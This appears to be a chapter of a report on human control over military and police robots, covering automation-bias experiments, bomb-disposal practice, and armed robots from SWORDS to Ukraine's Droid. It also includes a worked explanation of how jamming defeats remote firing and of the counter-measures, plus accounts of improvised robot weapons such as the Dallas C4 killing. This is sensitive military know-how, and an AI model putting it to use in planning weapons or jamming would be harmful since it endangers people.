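The cadets received a small amount of course credit regardless of how well they did, half of them finished the survey within 12 minutes, and nobody could die as a result of their answers. It is hard to say how real stakes would affect an operator. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew warier of algorithms as decisions became more serious, so an operator might check more carefully if she knew that a man's life depended on her decision. Pressure from soldiers near the man could also lead her to approve more quickly.

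Anyone can find the correct answer in the aircraft task by comparing the wings and tail with a guide, but no guide shows whether a man in a doorway is about to fight, surrender or return to what he was doing. Like the rescue experiments, the aircraft tests also don't separate wrongful shots from other errors, because calling a friendly aircraft hostile counts the same as calling a hostile one friendly.

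The advice in these experiments was wrong about half of the time, far more often than in any system an army would knowingly buy. It repeatedly contradicted the participants, so they had good reason to stay alert. An operator who has approved two hundred correct labels in a week has much less reason to doubt the next one. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, because nobody in their experiment had a chance to act without a prompt. For a robot in a house, measuring these errors would mean testing whether the operator notices a child the software did not flag.

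Everyone took the test alone, but soldiers work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the organisation, and a test of individual bias would not detect it. They suggest experiments on whole teams. A laboratory team could include a commander who demands faster approvals, but the operator would still know that the man on the screen was in no danger. Evidence from people who knew that their decision could kill has to come from inquiries into real shootings, including those by Patriot missile crews in 2003.

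## Bomb-disposal robots in the field

Bomb-disposal technicians regularly make irreversible decisions based on what they see through a robot's cameras. Unlike the West Point cadets, who lost nothing by misjudging an aircraft, a technician who misjudges a bomb can kill herself or people nearby. Disposal teams have built their working habits around that danger.

### From the call to the neutralised device

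For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists about their work with robots. Their accounts show how a typical roadside job unfolds.

When a patrol finds a suspicious object or is warned about one, it calls in a bomb-disposal team of perhaps three people, who stop their truck well short of the object. The team leader has to decide where to stop and whom to move away, because the bomber may be watching. Insurgents sometimes waited for the disposal team to arrive before setting off the bomb by remote control, or used the bomb to draw the team within range of a sniper. They also wired bombs together in chains, so the object the patrol saw might not be the only one.

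The leader then decides how to approach. The people Carpenter interviewed agreed that a team should send the robot whenever it can. The operator drives it up to the object and looks at it from several sides to try to identify it. Factories make mines to standard designs, but an improvised bomb can have almost any shape, and its trigger may be a trip wire, a pressure bar, a magnetic or infrared sensor, or a radio. Leon, a Navy petty officer, said that technicians have a "major" and a "minor", as students do, and defer to whoever best knows the kind of device they are facing.

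Before touching the device, the technician describes the planned procedure to the others. Simon, a Marine master gunnery sergeant, said they either agree or tell him they don't think it will work. The leader listens, then decides. Carpenter points out that this is unusual in the armed forces, where junior members often have little say in what their leader does.

The robot now pulls out a wire, places a charge or fires a disrupter. Brady, an Army sergeant, recalled times when nobody could tell what pulling on part of a device would do, so they had the robot pull it. If the robot can't do the job, the team leader puts on a bomb suit and walks to the device. Afterwards, the team writes a report for analysts to use in intelligence work and instructors to use in training.

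Software could weaken some of the reasons for leaving these decisions to people more easily than others. Unfamiliar devices are partly a technical problem, because a program trained on enough bombs might recognise more of them than any one technician can. It would still struggle with a bomb whose builder had changed the design to defeat a recent disposal procedure. A shot from the disrupter cannot be undone, which is a reason for care but doesn't show whether a person or a program would be more careful.

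Blowing up a device where it lies may be the safest choice for the team, but it can destroy parts that would help investigators find the builder, and it may wreck the house next door. A slower method preserves more but keeps the street closed for longer. Even if software predicts each of these outcomes accurately, someone has to weigh them against each other and take responsibility for the result.

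Saying a plan aloud makes technicians give their reasons before they act, a safeguard that the aircraft experiments did not test. Colleagues with different specialities are less likely to share the technician's mistake than a second reviewer looking at the same label. Carpenter did not count how many errors this practice caught, so the evidence for it is the technicians' own confidence. Discussion also takes time, which a bomb-disposal team usually has unless the bomb has a timer or someone is lying injured beside it. But the operator of an armed robot may have only seconds before a person in a doorway is gone.

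### What technicians say about their robots

Carpenter recruited her participants through social networks and military contacts. Each filled in a questionnaire, and she then interviewed them individually from a loose list of questions. She searched the transcripts for patterns instead of testing a theory chosen in advance. This is a good way to learn how people work and what frustrates them, but it cannot show how often robots fail, because volunteers may have stronger opinions than their colleagues and will remember their worst days most clearly. One team leader, Jeremy, read his transcript and asked Carpenter to change "always" to "can" in "you always have problems with them".

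Even so, people from different services complained about the same things. Sarah, an Army specialist, said the robot would lose contact for two or three seconds and leave her disoriented. She learned to stop, turn the cameras and work out where the robot was before continuing. Aaron, an Army sergeant, had seen robots start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Mino, from the Air Force, remembered flat batteries and a machine that swerved into walls.

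Some robot failures put people back in danger. Jeremy described using a robot to place an explosive charge at the end of a shock tube, a thin tube that carries the signal to detonate. The tube sometimes tangled in the robot, and then someone had to walk out and free it.

Colin Angle's "shoot second" argument assumes that the operator's side is willing to lose the machine. Carpenter's interviews support that assumption fairly well. "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable," said Rashad, an Army staff sergeant. Some technicians gave their robots names, and Brady talked to his, a Talon called Elly, as he worked. But he said he would much rather lose a robot than a person. He still hesitated because each machine handled differently, and after four months he did not want to learn a new one.

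Jed, a Navy senior chief, gave a more practical reason for reluctance to risk a robot. When a bomb destroyed his team's robot, he said, you were "one step closer to having to get out of the truck yourself". A team with a spare can risk a robot more freely than a team that has to save its only one for the next bomb. The same would be true of an armed robot, so an operator's patience may depend on how many replacements her unit has.

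### Trials with police squads and soldiers

Other researchers tried to improve the robots by studying the people who use them. In 2005, according to *Adapting GOMS to Model Human-Robot Interaction*, Adams used goal-directed task analysis to study officers of the Nashville police bomb squad. In this method, the researcher starts from an operator's goals, works out which decisions each goal requires, and lists the information needed for each decision. For example, a technician deciding whether to fire a disrupter needs to know where the bomb's power source probably is, what lies behind it and whether the street is clear. The robot's camera may show her the bomb, but officers at the cordon have to tell her about the street. The analysis can therefore reveal information needs that a better camera would not meet.

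Georgia Tech's *Real-Time Cooperative Behavior for Tactical Mobile Robot Teams* (2001) describes an earlier military project intended to let ordinary soldiers direct whole teams of robots without being overloaded, by assembling a mission on a screen from ready-made behaviours. The researchers demonstrated robots approaching a building and inspecting a room at Fort Sam Houston, an Army post in Texas, and scouting indoors at a county academy that trains police and firefighters. They concluded that both students and military personnel could use the tools. Planning everything beforehand suits scouting, where a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, better than disposal, where the technician cannot choose a procedure until the robot has shown her the device.

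In *Development of a Test Bed for Evaluating Human-Robot Performance*, Scholtz, Theofanos and Antonishek argued that testing a disposal robot alone was not enough, and designed tasks that measure the robot and its operator together. Disposal operators struggled with a narrow, shaking picture once the robot was out of sight, so NREC, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre, developed a ring of small cameras that shows everything around the robot. *Enhanced Teleoperation* describes this system.

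Sheh and Mees (2016) complained in *Human-system interaction for bomb squad applications* that few such ideas reached working squads. They added cheap wide-angle cameras to a disposal robot already in service and experimented with where to put them. They report that the cameras improved performance on real missions. This is evidence that an idea from laboratory studies can work in the field, but real call-outs vary so much that it would be hard to say how much of the improvement came from the cameras.

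The Idaho National Laboratory let people choose how much of the job to give to the robot. *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing* (Walker and Gertman, 2010) describes two weeks of trials at a US Army test site with five soldiers and an expert in unexploded ordnance. The laboratory had put its own software on a PackBot and a Talon. Participants could steer with a game controller while the software prevented collisions, or click on a map and let the robot find its own way there. After less than 45 minutes of training, they used the robots to search boxes, sacks and piles of rubble for hidden metal and explosives.

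Five people did a longer search in which they could switch between the two methods. Four preferred to steer the robot themselves while searching, even between suspicious objects. All five used the controller to inspect objects closely. At the end, four clicked on the starting point and let the robot drive itself back. The fifth said later that he had forgotten the robot could do this.

People drove with the joystick pushed as far as it would go, but moved the robot's arm in small, careful steps. This fits Joseph Dyer's view that driving was the part of the job to automate first.

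When searching for mines, by contrast, most of the three people preferred to choose a destination and watch the Talon, stepping in only if necessary. They rated the mental effort at about half that of steering. The Talon swept its detector over the ground, determined whether it had found a mine, and put a virtual wall around each one that it would not cross.

Walker and Gertman concluded that people wanted more control when the task required more thought. They steered when they had to interpret the sensor readings themselves, and handed over control when the software interpreted the readings. This is convenient for the operator but slightly worrying, because people gave up control whether or not they had any evidence that the software's answers were right. The mines in this test were inert, but a missed mine in a real lane could kill the next person to walk there.

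Every participant trusted the system, one of them "completely", and said that the Army should field it. Their endorsement deserves limited weight because the laboratory was testing its own product and reported participants' opinions and effort, not how many hazards they missed. Bad weather and faults also cut the mine test short. The Talon had no video camera and mapped blades of grass as obstacles, and one participant said he would not run the robot without a camera. Another warned that the arm swung sideways too fast for safe work around explosives.

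### PackBot's service record

In the late 1990s, iRobot took the PackBot's ancestor to a night exercise in Colorado. The robot weighed less than 30 pounds (14 kg), while most military robots of the time weighed thousands. Defense One's *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* reports that it had to creep up to parked aircraft and film a sign without alerting a guard. The soldiers mainly asked for a tougher machine, because they planned to throw it off the back of a transport plane.

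PackBots first went to Afghanistan in 2002 to look for booby traps in tunnels. Roadside bombs in Iraq then made them much more important. When PackBots began snipping wires, insurgents buried the wires, and the Pentagon asked iRobot for a version that could dig. PackBots also took part in the search and rescue after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later worked in the damaged nuclear plant at Fukushima, where radiation was too strong for people.

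The figures for their success differ a good deal in quality.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| More than 3,500 iRobot machines in service in 2010 with the US and 20 allied countries, most of them for bomb disposal | Dyer, an executive of the maker, in Scientific American |
| More than 4,000 PackBots deployed by the robot's twentieth anniversary | Defense One |
| More than 260 of the US Navy's disposal robots damaged by blasts from 1997 to 2012 | One defence official's count |
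| At least one human casualty avoided for each damaged robot | The same official's inference |
| Thousands of lives saved by the disposal robots of all US services | An estimate by Ellen Purdy, who ran the Pentagon's ground-robot programme |

The number of robots damaged by bombs is an imperfect measure of how many technicians the robots protected. It may be too high, because without a robot the team might have blown up the device from a distance, and in some cases the robot's clumsy handling may have set it off. But it leaves out robots that disarmed a bomb and came back undamaged, some of which also spared someone a dangerous walk.

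Purdy's estimate is plausible if it includes soldiers and civilians whom the disarmed bombs would otherwise have killed, but nobody can count them. Both officials also worked on the programmes they were praising. The robots very probably saved many lives by keeping people at a distance. Their record can't show whether human decisions were better than a machine's would have been, because the services had no autonomous disposal robot for comparison.

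### What software had taken over by 2026

Driving has changed the most, starting with the cruise control and automatic return that Dyer described to Scientific American in 2010. NREC's camera system included "click and go" driving, which was much like the map control in the Idaho trial. Endeavor Robotics, which took over iRobot's military business, later developed a PackBot that needed no operator, and simulated missions in which it would enter buildings, map them, and mark chemicals or radiation.

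ADS's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* (2025) describes a four-day British trial in which four-legged robots climbed stairs, inspected bombs and fired disrupters at them. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, ran the trial. The bombs were part of simulated scenarios, and disposal experts on site gave their opinions, according to Forces News. IET's *MOD successfully trials robot dogs for bomb disposal* says the robots opened and closed doors autonomously, but its list of tasks does not describe the disrupter shots as autonomous. According to Defence Online, the programme's aims include having robots perform more tasks "remotely" and making delicate movements more reliable with less work for the operator.

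Software that steadies an arm can help a technician without choosing what the arm should do. Britain is also paying for better direct control. Its £32 million project is buying 50 T4 disposal robots whose controls let the operator feel some of what the arm touches, according to DE&S's *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*. British Army disposal teams attend thousands of call-outs a year, according to the government's *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*, so saving even a little effort on each one would save a lot overall.

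The most recent change to the job is in searching. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, a British government announcement from April 2026, describes a trial in which small drones flew over dozens of replica mines and munitions at an Army disposal regiment's base in Essex. The drones sent their data to soldiers, who used AI tools to locate and identify the objects. Dstl's engineers could quickly retrain the software to recognise new threats, which partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar devices. The Army planned more trials before buying anything.

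The announcement doesn't give the software's detection rate, which is the number a technician would most need. If the software marks 48 of 50 mines on a map, she may be less careful around the two it missed. That would be an error of omission of a kind that the aircraft experiments could not measure.

By 2026, software could do much of the driving and some of the searching, and could help operate the robot's arm. In the methods that armies and police described, the technician still chose the procedure, decided whether to fire the disrupter and judged whether the place was safe again.

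### A mine in an alley and a bomb in Dallas

Disposal and scouting robots can become weapons with very little work. According to Defense One, American soldiers in Iraq in the mid-2000s duct-taped a claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, to a small surveillance robot, sent it down an alley and killed a man. Purpose-built armed robots were developed separately.

Police in Dallas did something similar in July 2016, after Micah Johnson shot sixteen people, killing five police officers, and barricaded himself in a college building. At 2:30 a.m., with negotiators already there, the police chief asked his tactical team for a plan that would keep everyone else out of Johnson's line of fire. Within half an hour the team had brought in a Remotec Andros, a wheeled robot bought for bomb disposal. They attached a pound of C4 explosive to its arm, drove it down the hallway and killed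 him. According to Defense One, this was the first time anyone had used a robot, including a drone, to kill a person on US soil.

People made every decision in Dallas, from choosing the target and planning the attack to driving the robot and setting off the charge. The killing therefore doesn't show how an autonomous weapon would behave, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. It is evidence that a manufacturer's intentions have little effect on how a customer uses a robot. The police needed only explosive and half an hour to turn an unarmed robot into a weapon, and they did it without new software.

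Dallas also complicates Angle's "shoot second" argument. The robot kept the officers out of danger, as he said it would, but they used it to kill Johnson rather than wait. They may have been right, since he had already killed officers and could have killed more, but the robot could also have carried a telephone to him instead of explosive. Officers who are out of danger can choose to wait, and whether they do depends on their orders, their fears and how tired they are.

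Defense One asks whether the ordinary justification for killing in self-defence still holds when one side sends a machine that cannot die. Johnson was no threat to the robot, so the police had to justify killing him by the danger he posed to people elsewhere in the building, or to officers who would eventually have had to go in after him. The soldiers in Iraq did not need to show such a danger, because the law of war allows an attack on an enemy fighter who is threatening nobody at that moment. But they had to know that the man in the alley was a fighter, and Defense One does not report how they knew.

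## Armed ground robots in the field

### SWORDS in Iraq

The US Army sent three SWORDS robots, each armed with a light machine gun, to Iraq in June 2007, according to *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College. The Washington Times (2005) had reported that a SWORDS fired only after its operator identified a target on the robot's video and pressed a button.

Besides the safety changes that Dean and Zecca list, such as the arming sequence and the power-down switch, engineers made SWORDS ignore any command that did not arrive right away, according to a press report that the blogger jjwiseman (2007) quoted. This change bears directly on the operator's judgement, because a weak signal had previously delayed commands by up to eight seconds.

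An operator decides to fire based on the scene on her screen. Eight seconds later, the man who was aiming a rifle may have dropped it, or a child may have run in front of him. If the gun fires on the old command, a human is still in the loop, but she approved the shot before the situation changed. Discarding commands that arrive late limits how long each approval remains valid.

In 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had withdrawn its SWORDS robots from Iraq because a gun had started moving without a command. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) corrected the story. Kevin Fahey, the Army official whom the magazine had quoted, said the robots were still deployed, and a spokeswoman for their maker, Foster-Miller, called the story an "urban legend". She acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification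 in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. The third happened when testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut off, and it slid downhill. The company had an interest in playing down the faults.

Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, told National Defense that senior Army leaders had safety concerns and kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags instead of letting them patrol. If a mobile weapon can't move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? He thought the Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with.

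SWORDS probably never fired at anyone. According to an Army statement quoted by Shay, the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the gun in combat, and the project had no funding at the time. The deployment therefore produced no evidence about how well a remote operator chooses whom to shoot. It did show that human control of the trigger was not enough to win commanders' trust, because they also worried about the robot moving by itself.

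Shay approved of the Army's caution. She argued that even a remotely controlled gun would make violations of the law of war more likely in Iraq and Afghanistan, where soldiers already struggled to tell fighters from civilians.

### Guns and patrols on guarded borders

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin built for the border with North Korea. It does not move, so any autonomy it has is in finding targets and firing at them. Lin and colleagues reported in 2008 that it had a fully automatic mode, and Lawfare lists several other sources that agree, including Ronald Arkin and major news organisations. Samsung Techwin denied this, telling Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the "fire" button. A company spokesman said in 2010 that the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

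The number of reports is weaker evidence than it seems because news organisations often repeat each other, but the denials are weak evidence too. Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry*, a copy of the same essay, concludes that nobody can be sure, and that neither the company nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode if there were one. Peter Asaro suggested that this was because the South Koreans had received a lot of bad press about killer robots on their border.

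A later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis 2, has an automatic setting that its maker and the South Korean military have tested extensively, according to StrategyPage (2020). Its sensors can detect people up to three kilometres away. It has many safeguards against accidental firing, but the maker can modify most of them at a customer's request so that the software both detects people and fires. StrategyPage could not establish whether the gun had ever shot anyone in that mode.

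An inspector could see whether such a gun was able to fire by itself, but not how its owner would later set it. Identification is simpler in a forbidden zone, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to be there, but it is still necessary. StrategyPage mentions a few incidents of people entering zones guarded by exported guns, and on the Korean border a man walking south may be a soldier who wants to defect.

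The Israeli army used the Guardium, a driverless buggy, to patrol the fence around Gaza from about 2008. It could follow a programmed route by itself while people in a control room watched its cameras and took over when needed. Its makers offered a remotely operated weapon for it, but it is publicly known for patrols, and no shooting by it is well documented.

### Uran-9 in Syria

In 2017 Russia took a much bigger machine, the Uran-9, to Syria. It is the size of a small tank and carries a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles, which its operators fire by radio from a command post. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the Russian defence ministry, told a conference in St Petersburg about the robot's problems in Syria.

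Operators in Syria were supposed to control Russia's Uran-9 from several kilometres away, but among low buildings they managed only 300 to 500 metres, according to AFPC, an American foreign-policy think tank, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half, as Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018) also reported. The gun had faults and could not fire on the move. Army Recognition gives a much shorter control range of 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings. Taller buildings would block more of the signal, but the figure is so low that it may be a mistake.

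C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) relays a different account from an industry source. He said the vehicle had "demonstrated high performance" and that engineers were improving its range, response time and data link, which are roughly the things Anisimov said had failed. Anisimov's account is more believable, because a defence ministry researcher has little reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon.

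It is less certain whether the Uran-9 fought anyone. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, told SOFREP that tests in Syria should have attracted a lot of attention in Russia, which wanted to sell the vehicle abroad, but he had seen none. The radio failures are credible either way, since buildings weaken radio signals.

### Ukraine's robots and their numbers

Ukraine is the first country to use ground robots in very large numbers. Its forces completed 31,398 missions with them in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Small Russian attack drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots took over the supply runs.

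Most of these missions involve no shooting, and the Kyiv Independent describes the vast majority as simple logistics. President Zelenskyy's figure of more than 20,000 "combat missions" in the first three months of the year, repeated by UNIAN, seems to come from much the same count. The system logs successful missions, so the totals can't be used to work out a failure rate. Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission, which gives them a reason to log everything, so some of the growth since January may come from better record-keeping. Still, if only one mission in a hundred was an attack, Ukrainian operators carried out about 300 robot attacks in October.

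The defence minister announced plans to order 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine's Robot Army Deploys the M2 Browning to Shield Front-Line Troops* (2026). The 25,000 includes ground robots of all kinds, not only armed ones.

The best-known armed ground robot is DevDroid's Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with an M2 Browning heavy machine gun. The gun weighs 84 pounds (38 kg) without ammunition or mount, so it is awkward for soldiers to carry but light enough for a vehicle. According to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, the operator watches the Droid's cameras on a tablet, a ballistic computer helps with aiming, and the detection software was trained on real combat footage.

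In August 2026 several units were testing a four-wheeled robot with a cheaper weapon, two ordinary Kalashnikov rifles side by side, according to InternetUA's *На фронті Сили оборони тестують нові роботизовані турелі з автоматами* (2026). Heavier weapons include the Buria, a grenade-launcher turret made by Frontline Robotics, another Ukrainian company.

Different outlets put the Droid's operating range at 5, 22 or 24 kilometres. These figures may all be correct for different radios or for satellite control, but a buyer could not tell from them how far away an operator can safely sit.

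News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) is unclear about what "autonomous" means. It describes robots with the Buria turret as driving "autonomously" towards Russian positions, but then quotes a Frontline Robotics executive as saying that two operators drive them from 20 to 50 kilometres away. It also lists 48 hours of autonomous operation for the turret. If people drive the robot the whole time, this figure probably refers to how long the turret can run without maintenance or a new battery.

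### What the engagements show

In the longest engagement on record, Ukraine's Third Army Corps used a Droid to defend several positions over 45 days. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* relays the account of the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych. The robot left every two days so that a team more than two miles (three kilometres) behind the front could service it and reload the gun. Russian troops attacked daily, often in weather that grounded ordinary drones. Zinkevych said they never hit the robot or realised it was there.

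This was close to what the Army had done with SWORDS, except that the Droid could leave and come back. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who runs a Ukrainian battalion's robots, told Business Insider that Russian troops shoot back at the place a burst came from, so a gun that can move has an advantage over a fixed one.

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports another attack, near Dobropillya in eastern Ukraine, in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. The drones gave the Ukrainians views of the squad in addition to those from the robots' cameras. No armed robot in the remote-control experiments had that help. Noone adds that the Russians never heard the robots, but nobody could have checked this with the squad because all five men were killed.

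In November 2026, Russian sources reported that Ukraine had attacked near the town of Lyman with 28 armed robots. Defense Express reported in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* that some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others carried explosives to blow themselves up. Axe (2026) concluded in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the attack. The number of robots is uncertain because soldiers who have beaten off an attack may exaggerate its size.

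These accounts come mostly from the units, companies and governments involved. They are fairly good evidence that robots can hold ground and kill soldiers, but poor evidence about mistakes, because a unit that shot the wrong person would be unlikely to publicise it.

The loss figures are inconsistent too. Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that Ukraine claimed in November to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year alone, while its General Staff counted only 3,213 since 2022. The larger figure may include robots that were damaged or hit more than once, or one of the tallies may be wrong. A Ukrainian platoon commander said his unit lost three or four robots in some weeks, according to UNIAN. The robots cost from about $1,000 to $64,000 each.

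As far as anyone has established, people chose the targets throughout. The Center for Strategic and International Studies study found this in the spring of 2026, and the later engagements also had operators. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI could automate part of the process of attacking a target, but that the goal was battlefield effectiveness rather than complete autonomy.

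### How jamming stops a remotely fired gun

An enemy who cannot destroy an armed robot can try to cut it off from its operator. This could happen after the operator of a machine-gun robot has decided to fire.

1. She presses the trigger, and her control unit sends the command as a short digital message on an agreed frequency.
2. A jammer near the robot transmits noise on the same frequency.
3. The robot's receiver picks up both signals. The noise corrupts the message, a built-in check detects the errors, and the robot discards it.
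4. The control unit receives no acknowledgement and sends the message again. If the jamming is patchy, one of the repeats may get through several seconds late.
5. If nothing gets through for long enough, the robot follows whatever instructions its designers wrote for a lost link. It may stop, drive back or carry on.

The jammer has an advantage because it can be closer to the robot. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a jammer 500 metres from the robot transmits with the same power as an operator 5 kilometres away, the noise at the robot is (5,000 ÷ 500)² = 100 times as strong as the command.

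One defence against jamming is to keep changing frequency. If the link hops among 200 channels in an order that the enemy can't predict, the jammer has to spread its power over all of them. The noise in each channel is then a two-hundredth of the total and only half as strong as the command. The enemy can respond with a transmitter four times as powerful, but it will be larger and easier to find.

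A jammer near the robot may block the operator's commands but not the video, because the operator's receiver is 5 kilometres away. She can then see the video but cannot control the gun. If the robot fires unless she vetoes the shot, she may watch a man put his hands up and be unable to stop the robot from firing.

### Remedies for a broken link

A relay is a second radio closer to the robot, usually on a mast, a drone or another vehicle. Moving the transmitter from 5 kilometres to 1 kilometre away makes the command signal 25 times as strong and cuts the jammer's advantage from hundredfold to fourfold. But the enemy can shoot down the relay.

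Ukraine mainly uses Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that Starlink is "not impervious" to jamming but can switch rapidly between frequencies. Starlink has also removed a limit that Shay described in 2010, when an operator in a town had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. Military satellites then orbited 22,300 miles up, so each signal took about a quarter of a second to arrive, and local radio did not carry far through concrete. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 340 miles, and Ukrainian operators now sit tens of kilometres from their robots.

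Starlink is a commercial service, however, and it cut off the Russian military's access in February 2026. Russia is working with China on a cheaper way to jam it, according to Noone. Much of Ukraine's ability to keep a person in control of these guns therefore depends on a company's decisions and on how long its signal stays hard to jam.

Fibre-optic cable avoids jamming because it uses no radio signal. The Talon and the PackBot had it as an option twenty years ago. The robot unwinds the cable as it drives, so the length of the cable limits its range, and shellfire or another vehicle's tracks can cut the cable. A robot that has to return for ammunition every two days, as Zinkevych's did, would need a new cable for most trips. Cable therefore suits bomb disposal or a one-way attack better than a long defence.

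Designers can also make the gun lock itself when the link fails, so that no unapproved shot can hit a bystander. But robots that stop where the link fails are easy to hit. iRobot's routine, which backs a robot out along the path it took in, would save some of them.

Self-driving can make it easier to keep a person in charge of firing. At the Droid's top speed of 7 km/h, a 20-kilometre journey like the one by the National Guard's robot takes nearly three hours. If an operator steers all the way, jamming at any point can end the mission, whereas a robot that drives itself needs a link only for the few minutes when the operator is looking for targets and shooting. Self-driving is still hard to achieve, because even good machine vision struggles with ground as churned up as Ukraine's, according to Noone.

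With terminal guidance, the operator still chooses the target, but she can't change her mind after the link fails. A flying attack drone at 100 km/h covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A ground robot carrying explosives at 7 km/h needs more than two and a half minutes, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or for a medic to reach him. The software may also lose track of the soldier behind a wall and lock on to somebody else. Terminal guidance is therefore much easier to justify for a fast weapon, or against a parked vehicle, than for a slow robot following a person. A designer could borrow the expiry time from SWORDS and make the weapon abandon the attack after a set number of seconds.

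Full autonomy needs no link at all, so jamming cannot stop the robot, but its own side can't stop it either.

| Remedy | Main weakness | Who chooses the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The enemy can destroy it | The operator |
| Satellite link | Depends on the provider and on the enemy's jammers | The operator |
| Fibre-optic cable | Short reach, and the cable can break | The operator |
| Gun locks when the link fails | Jamming disables the robot | The operator |
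| Self-driving, with a link only for firing | Rough ground, and jamming at the last moment | The operator |
| Terminal guidance | Nobody can call off the attack once the link fails | The operator, but in advance |
| Full autonomy | Nobody can correct a mistake | The software |

Lost links are the best military argument for taking the human out of the loop, and the Uran-9 shows that they are a real problem. But most of the remedies still let a person choose the target, and Ukraine has achieved a lot with them. Autonomous firing might not have saved the robots at Lyman either. If Axe is right that drones stopped that attack, the most helpful autonomous system would have been a gun that could shoot down drones.

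### Speed against drones and speed against people

Armies also argue that a person is too slow. How good this argument is depends almost entirely on the target.

In October 2026 Ukraine's air force said that robotic machine-gun turrets had shot down Russian jet-powered drones. austereaero's *Ukraine Is Using AI-Controlled Machine Guns to Shoot Down Jet-Powered Drones* describes one such turret, Sky Sentinel, which tracks a target and calculates where to aim and when to fire. A drone flying at 300 miles an hour travels 134 metres a second and crosses the last kilometre in about seven and a half seconds. If it is flying across the gunner's view and a bullet takes one second to reach it, the gun has to aim 134 metres ahead, a distance that computers can work out much better than people can.

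Even against drones, much of the benefit comes from automatic aiming. A person might be able to approve one shot in seven seconds, but not if she notices the drone late or if five arrive together. In those cases automatic firing makes sense, as it does for guns that defend ships against missiles. Software errors usually waste ammunition or destroy a friendly drone, but they are far more serious if the target is an aircraft with people in it.

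Nothing in the accounts of Dobropillya and Zinkevych's robot suggests that a human decision was too slow. An infantryman walking towards a robot at 1.5 metres a second takes more than five minutes to cover 500 metres. The operators at Dobropillya were attacking men who, by Noone's account, didn't know they had been found. Zinkevych's robot held its positions for 45 days with a person at the controls.

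The decision is harder when a soldier shows himself for only two seconds as he runs between buildings, or may be about to fire an anti-tank weapon at the robot. An operator who waits to be sure will sometimes miss the chance to fire and lose the robot. If the robot was guarding a position, soldiers may then die trying to retake it. Requiring a person's approval therefore puts soldiers as well as equipment at greater risk, although there is too little evidence from Ukraine to estimate how much greater.

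Shooting at drones and shooting at people are hard to keep separate because the same gun can do both. A lighter version of the Droid used automatic tracking to help shoot down a Russian attack drone, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone*. A designer could allow automatic fire only at airborne objects moving faster than 15 metres a second, which is faster than anyone can run. That would exclude people on foot, but also hovering drones. Bullets that miss could still hit people, because drones often fly low when they attack ground robots and the gun may be almost level when it fires. An army would also have to make sure that nobody in the field could remove the minimum speed by changing the settings.

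### Too few operators

The remaining military argument for armed robots is that they save manpower. Shay rejected it because each robot needed its own operator and somebody had to repair it. That objection still seems broadly right. The Buria needs two operators, so running one around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take six people, plus maintenance staff. An infantry position might need no more people than that. Robots in Ukraine clearly keep soldiers out of danger, but it is less clear that they reduce the number of soldiers an army needs.

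Automating the search would help the operator and still leave the decision to fire to her. Suppose one person oversees ten sentry robots, the software on each alerts her once an hour, and she needs two minutes to judge each alert. She is busy for 20 minutes of every hour, which is comfortable. But if an attack sets off all ten alarms at once, she will not get to the last one for 18 minutes. An army that has planned for quiet days will be tempted to let the guns fire without her approval during an attack, when her judgement matters most.

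Unlike infantry, a remote operator can switch sectors within moments, taking over a robot 30 kilometres away if the link and the controls allow it. An army could therefore keep operators in reserve, as it does troops. Ukraine is not yet well placed to do this, because it has about 550 models of ground robot from 270 manufacturers. A Ukrainian officer, Ivan Halenko, complained that they differ even in their nuts, bolts and power connectors, according to BGR. If the controls differ as much, a reserve operator may not know how to work the robot she is assigned.

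## Inquiries into killings where a person held the decision

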